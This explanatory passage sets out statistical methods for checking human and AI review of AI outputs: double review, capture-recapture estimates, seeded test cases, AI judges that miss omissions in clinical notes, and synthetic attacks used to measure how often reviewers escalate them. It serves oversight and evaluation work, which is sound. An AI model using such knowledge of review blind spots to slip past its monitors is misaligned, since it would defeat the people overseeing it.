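For the same number of reviews, checking every answer twice can find fewer errors than checking twice as many answers once. If each reviewer independently misses half the errors, reviewing 200 answers once finds about five of their ten errors, while reviewing 100 answers twice finds between three and four of their five. In this example, the company should count an answer as suspect if either reviewer rejects it, since requiring both to reject it would miss three quarters of the errors.

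The overlap between reviewers also helps to estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose two people each read the same 2,000 answers and each finds 50 errors, with 25 in common. If they miss errors independently, the estimated total is $50 \times 50 / 25 = 100$. But some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If the overlap were 35 for that reason, the estimate would fall to 71, and the company would overestimate how thorough its reviewers are.

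Known test cases are cheaper and don't depend on that assumption. They measure how often verdicts are right, whereas repeated old answers can reveal a change in reviewers' standards. If the company slips ten test cases into the queue each day and half are wrong answers, it will have 150 wrong answers after a month. The company can then measure a catch rate of about 50% with a standard error of four percentage points. With ten reviewers, each would see only 15 of the wrong answers, and the standard error of 13 points would be too large to compare individuals. The company can use the measured catch rate and false alarm rate to correct its estimated error rate, as it would for an AI labeller.

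Ten cases a day would do little to reduce the prevalence effect, since they would raise the share of wrong answers in a random queue only from 5% to about 7%. To reach 20%, the company would need about 32 wrong test cases a day, or 16% of its budget.

An AI judge can give a second opinion without using any of the 200 reviews, but it may overlook different things. Fox and colleagues tested whether eight judge designs scored a flawed clinical note lower than the same note without the flaw. Random guessing would be right half the time. The judges were right 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when something was missing. Rewording the instructions didn't solve this. Listing the facts from the consultation and checking each against the note helped, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

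An answer about a medicine dose that doesn't mention a pharmacist is an omission of this kind. A judge that is asked only to find problems in general may well pass the answer. The question "Does the answer tell the user to check with a pharmacist?" is much easier for both the judge and human reviewers.

When there are very few reviews, those set aside for checking reviewers are probably best used on test cases. At Anthropic's pace of about 50 reviews a week, reviewing everything twice would halve the number of transcripts that people read. Five synthetic attacks a week would take a tenth of the reviews and provide 260 test cases in a year. They would also measure the share of attacks reaching human review that reviewers escalate, which is one of the figures GovAI wants companies to publish.
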